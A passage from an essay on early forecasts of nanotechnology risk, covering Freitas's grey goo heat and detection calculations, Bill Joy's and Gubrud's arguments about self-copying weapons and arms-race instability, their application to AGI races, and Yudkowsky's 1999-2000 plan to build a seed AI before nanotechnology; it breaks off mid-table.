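Heat was harder to avoid. He estimated that replicators would release about 100 megajoules (MJ) for every kilogram of new machinery they built, so if they worked too fast they would boil or burn their own food. He supposed that they had already converted half of all living matter and were about to double one last time, then asked how long this doubling must take to keep the Earth's surface at or below a temperature T.

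time = heat released ÷ (heat the Earth radiates per second at T − sunlight it absorbs per second)

The heat the Earth radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a hotter planet loses heat much faster. Replicators could therefore finish quickly on a very hot Earth or slowly on a slightly warmer one.

| Average surface temperature | Last doubling, at 100 MJ/kg | Last doubling, at 0.1 MJ/kg |
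|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 47°C | 46 days | about an hour |
| 100°C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

This model leaves out greenhouse gases, so it puts Earth's temperature at 8°C without replicators, and the first row represents a warming of 4°C. Freitas considered this close to the smallest rise climatologists would notice immediately. He concluded that grey goo would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere if it stayed within this limit.

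But 20 months is the time for only the last doubling. Once the machines reach the heat limit, their total heat output can't rise, so each time their number doubles, each machine has to work half as fast. Every doubling then takes twice as long as the one before, the reverse of Yudkowsky's feedback series. Together, the heat-limited doublings take about twice as long as the last one, so by Freitas's reasoning the whole process would take more than three years.

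The heat would also make the replicators easy to detect early. In an example with the limit at 27°C, the replicators reached it after converting only 0.001% of living matter, when they still needed 17 doublings and about seven months to convert the rest. Slower replicators would be harder to detect by their heat but would need many years. If they ate slowly enough, plants might grow back as fast as the replicators consumed them. Freitas put the threshold for this between 0.4% and 10% of living matter a year.

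Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring, for example by infrared satellites, would detect every kind of grey goo he had examined early enough to mount a defence. This conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 100 MJ/kg. Drexler thought that a machine might in theory need only 0.1 MJ/kg, which would shorten the 19 months to 14 hours. Freitas knew of no design that came close to this, and noted that living things, after ages of evolution, still use about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they take in.

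The heat limit also matters less for replicators that don't eat living things. Freitas considered airborne machines, or "gray dust", that would build themselves from the elements in air and run on sunlight. If somebody spread them widely enough, they could block out the sun in two days. Instruments that measure sunlight would detect them only about three and a half hours before the process finished, though better dust monitors might do so sooner. To clear the sky, he proposed dropping 88,000 tonnes of tiny robots carrying nets from a million sites around the world. Governments would have to build and position these robots in advance, using nanotechnology as advanced as the attacker's.

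In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) raised several concerns about Freitas's paper but thanked him for bringing hard numbers to a debate too often about generalities. Frank Schirrmacher, a German newspaper editor, wrote on the website Edge that the paper had gone to the officials in charge of President Clinton's nanotechnology initiative. He found this extraordinary because the technology was so far in the future that it was premature even to say it was in its "infancy".

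### From accidents to abuse

Freitas thought grey goo was very unlikely to arise purely by accident, because a machine that could eat any living thing would take a long and deliberate effort to design. He made one partial exception, for experiments that try to create artificial life, perhaps by letting designs evolve. In the near term, he worried more about simpler machines that ate a single uniform material. His example was machines that ate the rubber in tyres and the tar in roads, because traffic would spread them.

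Drexler had been making a similar argument since 1991. The chapter on accidents in *Unbounding the Future*, which he co-wrote, compares an industrial replicator to a car. Nobody worries that a car will escape into the woods and refuel itself from tree sap. An engineer could try to design a car that forages, but it would cost more and break down more often. Accidents, the book argues, cause crashes and explosions but not complex new abilities. Merkle made the same point about bacteria, which make all twenty amino acids because they must survive in a hostile world. A machine in a factory gets its parts delivered, so the ability to make them would only waste time and energy.

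In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Drexler and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that molecular manufacturing did not need free-living replicators. A "nanofactory" could use molecular machines that stay in place and work with chemicals people supply. Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's claim that such machines do not need to be able to move about, live off natural resources or mutate. In a newspaper article about the paper, *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler compared a nanofactory to a desktop printer with a fan and small rubber feet. He called grey goo an "obsolete distraction" and said that the main danger was what people would choose to do with the technology.

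The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology listed five abilities that grey goo would have to combine in one tiny device. It would have to move around, protect itself from chemicals and ultraviolet light, carry its own blueprints and computers, digest whatever it found, and build copies of itself. The small machines in a nanofactory only build, and they stop when unplugged. The Center concluded that there was "absolutely no risk" of creating grey goo by accident. That claim is too strong, given Freitas's exception for artificial life, but someone would probably have to add the other abilities on purpose to make grey goo.

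The 2004 proposal removes the free-living replicator, but nanofactories that can build more nanofactories can still double in number very quickly. People supply the materials and decide what the nanofactories make, so they could use them to make weapons just as quickly. Phoenix and Drexler therefore worried much more about deliberate misuse, above all war between states, than about accidents.

Drexler also had a motive for playing down grey goo. In 2006 he complained that fear of "nanobots" had made molecular manufacturing taboo in American policy for a decade. He wished he had chosen a less catchy name than "grey goo". But he did not invent his argument to win back support, because he and his co-authors had published most of it in 1991, years before the government programme he blamed for the taboo.

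### Bill Joy's argument

The person who did most to bring these fears to a wide audience was Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He had spent 25 years working on computer networks and software, so readers could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article for the April issue of *Wired*, traced his alarm to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. His argument has five steps:

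1. Computers would probably keep improving at the rate of Moore's law for another 30 years. By 2030 they would be about a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which seemed to make an intelligent robot possible. A robot that could copy itself would be only a small step further.
2. The breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years", or by 2020.
3. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) could all produce things that copy themselves, so a small release could do enormous damage.
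4. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons had usually required large programmes. The new technologies would require only knowledge.
5. Small groups, and even individuals, would therefore gain the power of mass destruction.

Joy had not always taken assemblers seriously. He enjoyed Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and spoke at Foresight's first nanotechnology conference in 1989, where he said that scientists could not ignore the ethical issues. Then physicists convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon, and he went back to software. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, which uses individual molecules as circuit components, was now practical. Joy had expected Moore's law to run into physical limits around 2010, but now thought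 it could continue until 2030, and he reread Drexler's book with much more alarm.

Hasslacher's news supports the first step better than the second, because a circuit made of molecules can't build anything, any more than a silicon chip can. Joy linked the two steps through investment. He expected molecular electronics to become enormously profitable within the decade, and thought investors would then put more into every kind of nanotechnology. But this argument has the same weakness as Drexler's claim that each step towards an assembler would pay for itself.

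The 2030 date for intelligent robots is a hardware forecast, and Joy had good reason to doubt it. He wrote that in his years of designing software and processors he had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine, because the results were so fragile. He took this as a sign that intelligent robots would probably not turn out as well as people hoped, but it was an equally good reason to expect them later than 2030.

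To show how high the stakes were, Joy cited other people's estimates. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, while Kurzweil thought humanity had a better than even chance of "making it through". Joy added that these figures left out many horrible outcomes short of extinction. He noted in a footnote that Leslie would put the risk even higher if we accept the doomsday argument, which holds that we should be reluctant to believe we are among the very earliest humans who will ever live.

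Joy cited Leslie's figure without its time span, which was the next five centuries. Spread evenly over that time, a 30% risk comes to only about 2% in any thirty years. Leslie's estimate also covered many dangers besides GNR. It is a reason to take extinction seriously, but it is almost no help in estimating the risk by 2030.

### Would defences keep up?

Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous research. The main reply was that defences would improve along with weapons, and that a ban would mostly stop the responsible groups who might build those defences. Freitas and Merkle made this argument in 2004, relying on Freitas's earlier calculations. Freitas had argued that defenders have several advantages while hostile replicators are still multiplying. Defenders can build up stocks beforehand, and their machines only have to fight, whereas the attacker's must also copy themselves. Destroying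 a complicated machine also usually takes less effort than building one.

Joy did not trust such a defence. In 1986 Drexler had proposed a shield of nanomachines to act as an immune system for the biosphere, and Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself. In a reply to Freitas later in 2000, he called any shield of this kind "outlandishly dangerous". Freitas had partly met this objection by preferring defensive machines that could not copy themselves, so a faulty one would not multiply. But he estimated that inspecting every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year would take 10²¹ machines. They would also have to distinguish hostile machines from dust and living cells, and a shared design flaw could do great damage even if none of them ever copied itself.

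Timing is a bigger problem for Freitas's defence, which works only if the defenders already have nanotechnology as good as the attacker's and have put their machines in place before an attack. For some time after the first assembler is built, they might meet neither condition. Calculations about heat and nets can't show that responsible groups will have the technology first. By late 2003 Joy had moved closer to his critics' position, and said that people should do whatever they could to "give the good guys a head start".

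### Is knowledge enough?

Other replies to Joy questioned whether knowledge alone would let a small group kill on a large scale. Drexler and his co-authors had made a version of this argument in 1991. They pointed out that nerve gas was not difficult to make, yet no terrorist had destroyed a city with it or even credibly threatened to. They thought terrorists were not the main worry as long as nanotechnology was harder to make than nerve gas. They also expected some warning, because violent movements usually send letter bombs before they build car bombs.

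In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, which showed that some groups were willing to attempt mass killing. The cult had plenty of money, trained chemists and its own production plant, but the attack killed only slightly more than a dozen people. The cult knew how to make a chemical weapon but was still far from able to cause mass destruction with it.

Nanofactories could narrow that gap. If a machine can build whatever its instructions describe, most of the skill is in the instructions, which anyone can copy. Freitas and Merkle saw a precedent in computer viruses. They retell a journalist's account of visiting an Austrian programmer in early 2004 who had written a free program for generating malicious software. The user only had to name the malware and select what it should do. Virus writers often took care not to release their work, but other people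 did release it, often without the skill to have written it themselves.

Drexler and his co-authors had accepted in 1991 that this could happen with nanotechnology. They wrote that if everyone were free to build anything, somebody would eventually make a dangerous replicator and release it, perhaps "out of sheer spite". They thought regulation could delay this, perhaps for a long time. The objection to Joy is therefore strong in the technology's first years but weakens as the equipment spreads. Joy's dates are for the first assembler and the first intelligent robot, but the small groups he describes would need cheap, widely available versions, which would come later.

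The replies also apply very unevenly to Joy's three technologies. A robot can't copy itself without factories for its parts and chips. Its software can copy itself easily, but Joy thought that runaway copying inside a computer network would at worst disable the network. The case against accidental grey goo depends on nobody having built or needing a free-living replicating machine. That case doesn't apply to genetic engineering, the only one of the three technologies that already had working physical replicators in 2000, because living cells replicate in the wild. Joy's main fear about genetic engineering was that somebody would deliberately create a plague, as a grieving biologist does in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*.

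## Arms races between states

Phoenix and Drexler thought war between states was a greater danger than accidents or terrorists. Mark Gubrud, of the physics department at the University of Maryland, had already made the most detailed argument for this view at Foresight's 1997 conference. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) claims that two countries with equally advanced molecular nanotechnology could not keep a stable armed peace. Each would have strong reasons to start building weapons before the other, and later to attack first. The likely result would be nanowar, a large-scale war fought with weapons made by this technology. Yudkowsky later drew on the paper when he argued about which technology should come first.

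The paper also contains one of the earliest known uses of the term "artificial general intelligence". Gubrud meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. He cared about such systems because people had always limited the pace of arms races, since even frightened and patriotic workers get tired, make mistakes, go home to rest and resist senseless wars.

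### Sixteen to one

Gubrud argued that if factories could copy themselves and needed few workers, the size of a country's arsenal would depend mainly on its technology and raw materials. He thought most countries had enough materials for an arsenal many times larger than any in history. A country could then multiply its forces at very little cost, and he doubted that governments would leave this capacity unused for long once a rival began to use it.

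Gubrud also supposed that the buildup might take only a day. The basic machines might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes. They would multiply until they ran short of material or energy, then build more specialised machines, which would make the weapons.

This speed makes delay dangerous. While both sides are doubling, each generation that a country loses leaves it with half as much as its rival. If both sides double every g hours and one starts h hours earlier, then:

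ratio of forces = 2^(h/g)

If each generation takes fifteen minutes and doubles the total, a one-hour head start gives the leader 16 times as much as its rival. Gubrud thought that an advantage of only a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack. A government that suspected its rival of starting could therefore not safely wait an hour to confirm it.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time, as the table shows.

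| Time to double | One hour's head start | One day's head start | One month's head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 to 1 | materials run out first | materials run out first |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 17 million to 1 | materials run out first |
| 1 day | 3% more | 2 to 1 | a billion to 1 |
| 1 month | 0.1% more | 2% more | 2 to 1 |
| 1 year | 0.01% more | 0.2% more | 6% more |

If factories double every month, a government has time to read intelligence reports, argue about them and consult its allies, but with a doubling time of fifteen minutes it would have to decide beforehand what to do or let a machine decide.

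Gubrud also expected countries to have more to fight about. He thought molecular manufacturing would open up the oceans, Antarctica and space, where ownership was unsettled, and replace world trade with local production. *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, similarly argues that countries that can supply all their own goods have less incentive to stay on good terms.

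### When the materials run out

Exponential growth cannot last, so a head start gives no permanent advantage in numbers if two countries have the same resources. Suppose each starts with 1 kg of self-copying machinery that doubles every 15 minutes, and each can gather a billion tonnes of material. Reaching that limit takes 40 doublings, or ten hours. If one country starts an hour early, it has 16 times as much new equipment as its rival when it reaches the limit and stops growing. The rival keeps doubling and draws level an hour later.

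The head start also matters little at the beginning if both states have ordinary armies. After two hours the leader has 256 kg of machinery and the rival has 16 kg. Suppose each already owns 10 million tonnes of conventional weapons. The leader's new production passes that figure after a little over eight hours, and its total forces are about 14 times as large as its rival's at the ten-hour mark. By the eleventh hour the two sides' forces are equal again.

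The dangerous period in this example therefore lasts less than three hours, but that is not reassuring, because the leader knows that its advantage is about to disappear. Gubrud described a country that starts early and in secret to compensate for inferior technology or resources. Once its enemy notices, the country may feel that it has to use its advantage before losing it. An established power that sees a competitor catching up has a similar reason to attack.

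Real rivals would not have identical resources or equally good machines, so one would end up stronger even if they started at the same time. Gubrud expected the race to continue after the materials ran out. Both sides would redesign their forces in response to each other and try to seize more material from the sea and space, which would by then be full of weapons.

### Two kinds of stability

Cold War strategists distinguished between arms-race stability and crisis stability. An arms race is stable if a country gains little by speeding up, because its rival will match it and small differences in timing hardly affect the balance. A crisis is stable if moving first, whether by mobilising, seizing territory or attacking, would give a country little advantage in the fighting that followed.

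A confrontation can be stable in one sense and unstable in the other. In the Cold War, both superpowers built far more missiles than they needed, but submarines made a crisis less dangerous. A country with missiles hidden at sea could wait to see whether an attack was real, because it could still retaliate later.

Self-copying factories would make the arms race unstable, because a small head start would become a large difference in forces. Altmann (2006), in *Military Nanotechnology*, treats this as a further kind of instability, "early-advantage instability". The instability would disappear once both sides had used up their materials.

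Crisis instability would then get worse, according to Gubrud. Nobody owns the open ocean or the space around the Earth, so both sides' weapons would mix there, and as their numbers grew each weapon would be closer to an enemy. The distance to the nearest enemy shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of weapons in a given volume. If each side has one small device in every cubic kilometre of sea, the nearest enemy is roughly a kilometre away, and a weapon moving at 10 metres a second would reach it in 100 seconds. With one device in every cubic metre, it would take about a tenth of a second. That is an extreme case, since filling the ocean at that density would take about 1.3 billion tonnes of devices per side even if each weighed only a milligram.

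An attacker could send a coded order in advance and have its whole fleet strike at the same moment. The victim's devices could be programmed to hit back, but they would first have to detect the attack, process the information and pass it on, and no signal travels faster than light. This delay matters more when a strike takes less time. Gubrud thought the problem would be worst in orbit, where some weapons might act at nearly the speed of light.

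He expected the same crowding to remove the submarines' protection, because an ocean full of tiny sensors would leave no hiding place for anything as large as a missile submarine. Land borders would be less dangerous, because an attack would still have to cross territory to reach its targets, but faster missiles could leave a government only minutes to respond.

Gubrud's historical example was the period from the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1949 to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In those years, long-range missiles cut the warning time for an attack to minutes, and a few accidents or bad decisions could have started a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. He thought a faster series of inventions would strain diplomacy and intelligence even more.

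### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being unable to protect its people from retaliation. Gubrud thought nanotechnology could weaken deterrence by digging deep shelters for an entire population, perhaps within days, and by building almost any number of interceptors. A country might also send insect-sized machines into its rival's territory during peacetime to disable nuclear weapons at a prearranged time. If the rival discovered these machines, it might get no further warning before losing its weapons.

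Governments could respond by building more nuclear bombs. By Gubrud's figures, the world had made about 125,000 nuclear explosives since 1945. He thought the United States could produce hundreds of thousands using ordinary technology, and that nanotechnology could raise the number into the millions. Radiation is likely to damage very small machines, so a country afraid of them might build bombs designed to make whole regions radioactive. This could create a new balance of terror much worse than the old one.

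Gubrud was not entirely consistent about deterrence. In his conclusion he writes that it will become obsolete, but earlier he writes that a very large nuclear arsenal "ought to serve as a sufficient deterrent". The two statements are easiest to reconcile if they refer to different kinds of war. Nuclear weapons might make an attack on a rival's cities irrational and still not prevent a fight between machines in the middle of the Pacific. A commander could hope to keep the fighting there, but Gubrud thought a confrontation on this scale would more likely get out of control.

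### Could one country stay ahead?

The argument so far depends on rivals being roughly equal in strength. Gubrud accepted that it would be technically possible for a country with a large enough lead to avoid an arms race by disarming everyone else, but he did not expect any country to get such a lead.

His main reason was economic. The research behind nanotechnology was spread across universities and companies in many countries, and the United States was at most a few years ahead of its nearest industrial rivals. He expected a race to begin once assemblers seemed to be about five years of serious effort away. The United States, Japan and Europe would lead it, and Russia, China, India, Israel and others would join. Being early would cost far more than being slightly late, so even a crash programme would gain only a few years. Without an obvious threat, governments probably wouldn't fund one,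 and the technology would develop alongside its commercial markets in several places at once.

In *Engines of Creation*, written during the Cold War, Drexler had put much more hope in the democracies developing assemblers first. As Altmann summarises the plan, the leading force would then limit what assemblers could do, seal them in and keep key information secret. This would give it time to build a shield of defensive nanomachines, which Drexler thought would protect people without threatening other countries. He also wanted treaties and cooperation with the Soviet Union, but did not want the democracies to give up their lead.

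By Gubrud's own numbers, a few years is an enormous lead. If factories can double every fifteen minutes, a country that is one week ahead can fill its arsenal long before anyone else starts. But he doubted that politicians would use the advantage. He thought early nanotechnology could not guarantee safety from a large nuclear arsenal, and that leaders of a democracy would probably refuse to start an unprovoked war, even against a country that had lost its nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, the democracy's rivals would be catching up. If he was right, a leading democracy would have a few years in which it could prevent an arms race, but it probably would not act.

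Drexler's plan avoids this problem if a shield can protect everyone without an attack. But Altmann saw no clear reason why defensive machines should be better than offensive ones. Other governments would also have to believe that a vast system of automated weapons was only a shield. Gubrud expected even civil-defence shelters to alarm a country's rivals, because a country whose population can survive retaliation is in a better position to attack.

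Drexler himself was less hopeful by 1991. *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of *Unbounding the Future*, describes a scenario in which Japan leads, Europe is second and the United States is catching up, and all three have secret military programmes. Military strategists try out the new weapons in war games and are shaken by the results. Altmann counts five scenarios in the book and finds that only one avoids catastrophe. In it, the democracies cooperate, inspect one another's research and put trade ahead of military competition.

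### What armed forces were paying for

Altmann, a German physicist who studies arms control, surveyed military nanotechnology in the early 2000s. None of the military programmes he described was an attempt to build a self-copying factory. *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (Altmann, 2005) estimates that the US government spent between a quarter and a third of its nanotechnology money on military research, four to ten times as much as the rest of the world combined spent on such research.

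This research covered electronics, materials and biology, and much of it was still basic science. The applications Altmann foresaw included:

- computers small enough to fit in glasses, uniforms and ammunition
- lighter and stronger materials for vehicles
- sensors scattered over a battlefield
- guns and bullets containing no metal
- implants that monitor a soldier's body, release drugs or connect to the brain
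- robots of all sizes, perhaps down to less than a millimetre
- small satellites that could attack other satellites

He thought most of these were at least ten years away.

In 2001, the national security group at a workshop sponsored by the US government predicted that inventions such as pilotless combat aircraft and treatments to help soldiers go without sleep would make the United States so strong that war would become less likely. Altmann objected that the group had not considered the arms races that might follow. Gubrud had criticised the Pentagon's plans of the 1990s for the same assumption about US strength. He thought its planners relied too heavily on the lessons of the 1991 war against Iraq, which had few resources, no allies and weapons a generation out of date.

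Gubrud expected a race only when assemblers came within reach, and nobody was close, so the spending figures can't be used to test his theory. He based his belief that no country would get far ahead on civilian industry, where the gap was much smaller than in military research, so the military gap is weaker evidence against that belief than it first appears.

Altmann also found that some of the instability Gubrud feared did not require assemblers. He judged that small battlefield sensors, and especially armed robots that choose their own targets, could make a military confrontation less stable, and he proposed limits on both. The danger here is that opposing machines, which ordinary factories could build, would react to each other faster than people can intervene.

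### Design, testing and slow arrival

A self-copying factory can produce bad weapons as quickly as good ones. With what Drexler called design-ahead, countries might have finished plans on the first day, but they could not know how the weapons would perform against an enemy's equally new ones. Gubrud expected untested, secret arsenals to make countries less sure that they could retaliate. Such arsenals should also make an attacker less sure that its first strike would work, but Gubrud gave this effect much less weight.

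James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, develops this objection in relation to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The collection is from RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Fearon points out that turning a brilliant idea for a drone swarm into something an army can use still takes factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions. A strike meant to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once is even harder, because thousands of uncertain steps have to go right and nobody can rehearse them. Full automation might remove many production delays, but it could not provide a realistic test of such a strike.

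Fearon also denies that a large advantage in industry or conventional weapons would let one country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. He thinks better missile defences would not change this, because a threatened country could use decoys, hide weapons on the seabed or smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities.

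If Fearon is right, being 16 times stronger for an hour is worth much less than Gubrud supposed, at least against a nuclear power. The argument does not apply to countries without nuclear weapons, and Fearon accepts that a military with better technology might still seize minor territory from a nuclear state. Gubrud's shelters are also a partial answer to Fearon, because they could save most of the population. They could not save the cities, though a country with self-copying factories might be able to rebuild quickly. Fearon also admits that if new technology did weaken deterrence, the rush to restore it could itself be dangerous.

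The technology might also arrive gradually. Gubrud expected early systems to be slower and to need special raw materials, more energy and controlled conditions such as vats of fluid. If they took a month to double, an hour's head start would give a lead of about 0.1%, and rivals would have time to notice a buildup and respond. This is a good reason to doubt that a sudden race would begin the day after the first assembler, but one could still begin later, once the machines became faster. A gradual arrival would also give more countries time to acquire the machines, making a lasting lead less likely and a confrontation between equals more likely.

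### The same argument about AI

Gubrud thought that AI could create most of these dangers even if assemblers never worked. Once machines can replace people at every stage of production, a country's industry can in principle copy itself, though ordinary factories would do so much more slowly than molecular ones. He thought the worst case would be nanotechnology and human-level AI arriving together.

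Analysts now apply similar reasoning to the United States and China. If either government believes that the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) will gain a decisive advantage, both have a reason to speed up. In the terms of the Cold War strategists, this belief makes the arms race unstable. Researchers at RAND modeled the choice of whether to race mathematically, weighing the expected benefit of being first against the expected risks, such as losing control of the AI or starting a war. They found that the race could become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had raced. If both governments think the risks outweigh the benefit, they have room to hold back.

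Belief in a first-mover advantage can affect decisions before anyone knows whether the advantage exists. RAND ran exercises in which participants had to advise the US government on how to respond to the development of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who expected such an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

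An arms race could also lead to an attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns that a great power may start a preventive war if it thinks a rival is about to build a superhuman AI. The article discusses a 2025 proposal called "mutual assured AI malfunction", under which countries would threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to deter one another from seeking dominance.

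The 2025 collection contains differing views on how far to accept this picture. Fearon doubts its central assumption, that getting to AGI first would let a country dominate a nuclear-armed rival, so he sees no case for a panicked race or a preventive attack. He worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons and spread distrust within a society.

Sarah Kreps, another political scientist, disagrees with Gubrud about speed. She argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which governments know powerful AI is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. Moving through that period quickly could be safer, if governments can observe one another's progress. She also expects AGI to help prevent wars by forecasting how other countries will react in a crisis. As a historical example, she cites the nuclear rivalry from 1945 to 1962, almost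 the same years that Gubrud used to show the danger of rapid change. In those years weapons changed fast and each side was deeply uncertain about the other, so the period can't show which of the two caused the danger.

Miles Brundage, who works on AI policy, takes a view closer to Gubrud's. He thinks competition already makes companies cut corners on safety and that the pace of change makes international crises likely. In 2025 he predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. He also warned that a government might strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

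Karl Mueller of RAND argues that even if no AI could make a disarming strike work, a government that feared one might still attack. Gubrud had made a similar argument in 1997. He thought it implausible that any country would get far enough ahead to disarm the others, but considered countries' fear of being disarmed the most compelling reason to expect an arms race.

Mueller later helped develop a strategy for reducing that fear. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the network of companies, computers and people behind American AI more resilient, partly so that rivals have less to gain by attacking it. They took the idea from the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country that can absorb an attack and carry on has less reason to strike first. This was true of the superpowers when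 their missiles were safe at sea.

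## Deciding which technology should come first

Most of the movement's forecasters asked when each technology would arrive, but Yudkowsky also asked which one had to arrive first. By January 1999, he was arguing that somebody had to build a superhuman AI before anyone built an assembler, and he cited Gubrud's paper on nanowar in support.

He used the idea of the Singularity to rank technologies. He thought that a mind much more intelligent than any person could protect the world from every other danger, including nanotechnology. He therefore considered a technology good if it led to such a mind, and bad if it was likely to kill everyone before one existed.

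### The message of January 1999

That month, a member of the Extropians' email list asked how people expected the next few major technologies to turn out. Yudkowsky predicted a "major storm" within fifteen years. He expected social change to speed up because of software that filtered information by pooling many people's judgements. He also expected neurohacking to cause religious riots and most governments to ban it. He thought nanotechnology might arrive at any time and that its first uses would be entirely destructive. He expected researchers at Zyvex or Foresight to publish their results naively, after which somebody would reduce the Earth to grey goo.

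He thought the most probable outcomes were grey goo and a nuclear war provoked by the threat of nanotechnology, and that the best hope was a seed AI. He expected the outcome to be settled by 2025, with 2005 as the earliest date and 2040 as the latest.

Nanotechnology could also help by supplying an enormously powerful computer for a seed AI. Yudkowsky thought that people should attempt a Singularity as soon as such a computer existed. But he expected the seed AIs of the day to be too crude, and he thought programs designed for unlimited computing power would need months of debugging, during which somebody would destroy the world.

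Billy Brown, another member of the list, thought this too pessimistic. He said that Foresight's people had worked hard on avoiding grey goo, and that a nuclear war would only set industry back a couple of decades, after which the Singularity would still happen. Yudkowsky answered that a shield of defensive nanomachines might stop a malfunctioning assembler but would always lose to military nanomachines. He also doubted that the survivors of a nuclear war would do better on their second attempt. He guessed that the industry needed for nanotechnology would recover faster than the internet, and that frightened people would object more to harmless ways of raising intelligence than to dangerous machines.

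### CRNS time

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) developed these ideas into a long programme of action. Yudkowsky announced it to the Extropians on New Year's Day in *SITE* (2000), which gave 2010 as the target date, "assuming we get started soon". He was describing how to change the future rather than predicting it, so his date was a goal that depended on work starting soon.

He called it CRNS time, for "Current Rate No Singularity". A technology's CRNS date is when it would arrive if work continued at the current pace and none of the other technologies arrived first. For nanotechnology, he started with 2015, the date Drexler had given *Wired* in 1995, and adjusted it for other experts' guesses and later developments. He gave it a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, and a 65% chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015. His midpoint was 2012, which he moved to 2010 or earlier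 after a series of laboratory advances and large investments.

| Technology | CRNS date | Years behind nanotechnology in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2012, later 2010 or earlier | – |
| Adults altered to be more rational ("Zetetics") | 2015 | 5 |
| AI | 2020 | 10 |
| Headbands linking brain and computer | 2020 | 10 |
| Children with enhanced minds, old enough to contribute | 2030 | 20 |
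| Uploading | 2040 | 30 |
| Uploading available everywhere | 2060 | 50 |

He described these figures as his own best guesses and did not explain how he had reached most of them.

The forecast dates can't all come true, because the first technology to arrive would change the dates of the rest. If nanotechnology arrived in 2010 and supplied a brain scanner, for example, uploading might follow by 2020 instead of 2040. But someone who wants uploading to come first can't rely on the 2020 date, because it assumes nanotechnology already exists. The CRNS date of 2040 shows how much work is left with current tools, and so how much faster people would have to work to finish before nanotechnology arrives. The date for AI likewise assumes that programmers have neither molecular computers nor colleagues with enhanced minds.

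Yudkowsky expected that once nanotechnology existed, either its computers would make AI possible much sooner than the table suggests or a war would make AI impossible. The table is therefore not a timeline, although it seems to leave ten years between the two technologies.

### From the dates to the plan

Yudkowsky's goal was at least one superhuman mind with enough power to prevent a catastrophe and decide what to do next. He defined failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System, and a war that killed billions would "probably count as at least a partial failure". He expected weapons made with nanotechnology to destroy the world if nobody intervened, so the goal had to be met before then.

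Uploading was too far behind to meet the deadline. Enhanced children were closer, but would need time to grow up. AI was ten years behind, and he thought money and programmers could close the gap. He concluded that people should build a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

The dates alone don't lead to this conclusion. In 2000, AI was forecast to be twenty years away at the current pace, and uploading forty. To finish by 2010, researchers would have to work twice as fast on AI and four times as fast on uploading. Yudkowsky thought uploading had essentially no chance of beating nanotechnology, but his preferred date for AI, 2005, also required working four times as fast. Headbands had the same CRNS date as AI, and more rational adults were expected five years sooner.

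He chose AI mainly because he believed it was easier to speed up. Uploading needs new scanning instruments and a great deal of neuroscience, while anyone with a computer can work on software. Enhancing people would also run into the bans he had predicted. These are sensible reasons, but he had no measurement of how much faster AI research could go. He called his figures for ease of investment "common-sense" numbers but did not give them.

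Yudkowsky's model for rapid progress was the World Wide Web, which had grown quickly because companies and volunteers built on the same free foundations. He proposed a free core for AI programs, called Aicore, and a new programming language, Flare. Earlier AI companies had promised to replace human experts and failed, so he suggested starting with more modest products, such as a tool that would help programmers find their mistakes. By his figure, computing already accounted for half of all American capital spending, so a tool that made software cheaper could support a whole industry. That industry's profits and volunteers would improve the core until a program could take over its own redesign. The last stage would run on a rented supercomputer.

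He thought about $100,000 would be enough to start, with $300,000 available to keep the project going for three years. That would pay for two programmers. He acknowledged that two people were unlikely to bring about the Singularity, and hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would pay for the rest.

He also warned his allies not to fight each other. Someone who preferred the first superhuman mind to be an uploaded person, because it might be kinder than an AI, would gain little by sabotaging AI research. A quarrel would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanowar more likely.

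### Thirty per cent or twenty

Yudkowsky called the art of choosing between futures "navigation". The method is to list the possible outcomes of each action, multiply each outcome's probability by its value, add up the results and choose the action with the highest total.

| | Nanowar | Singularity | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
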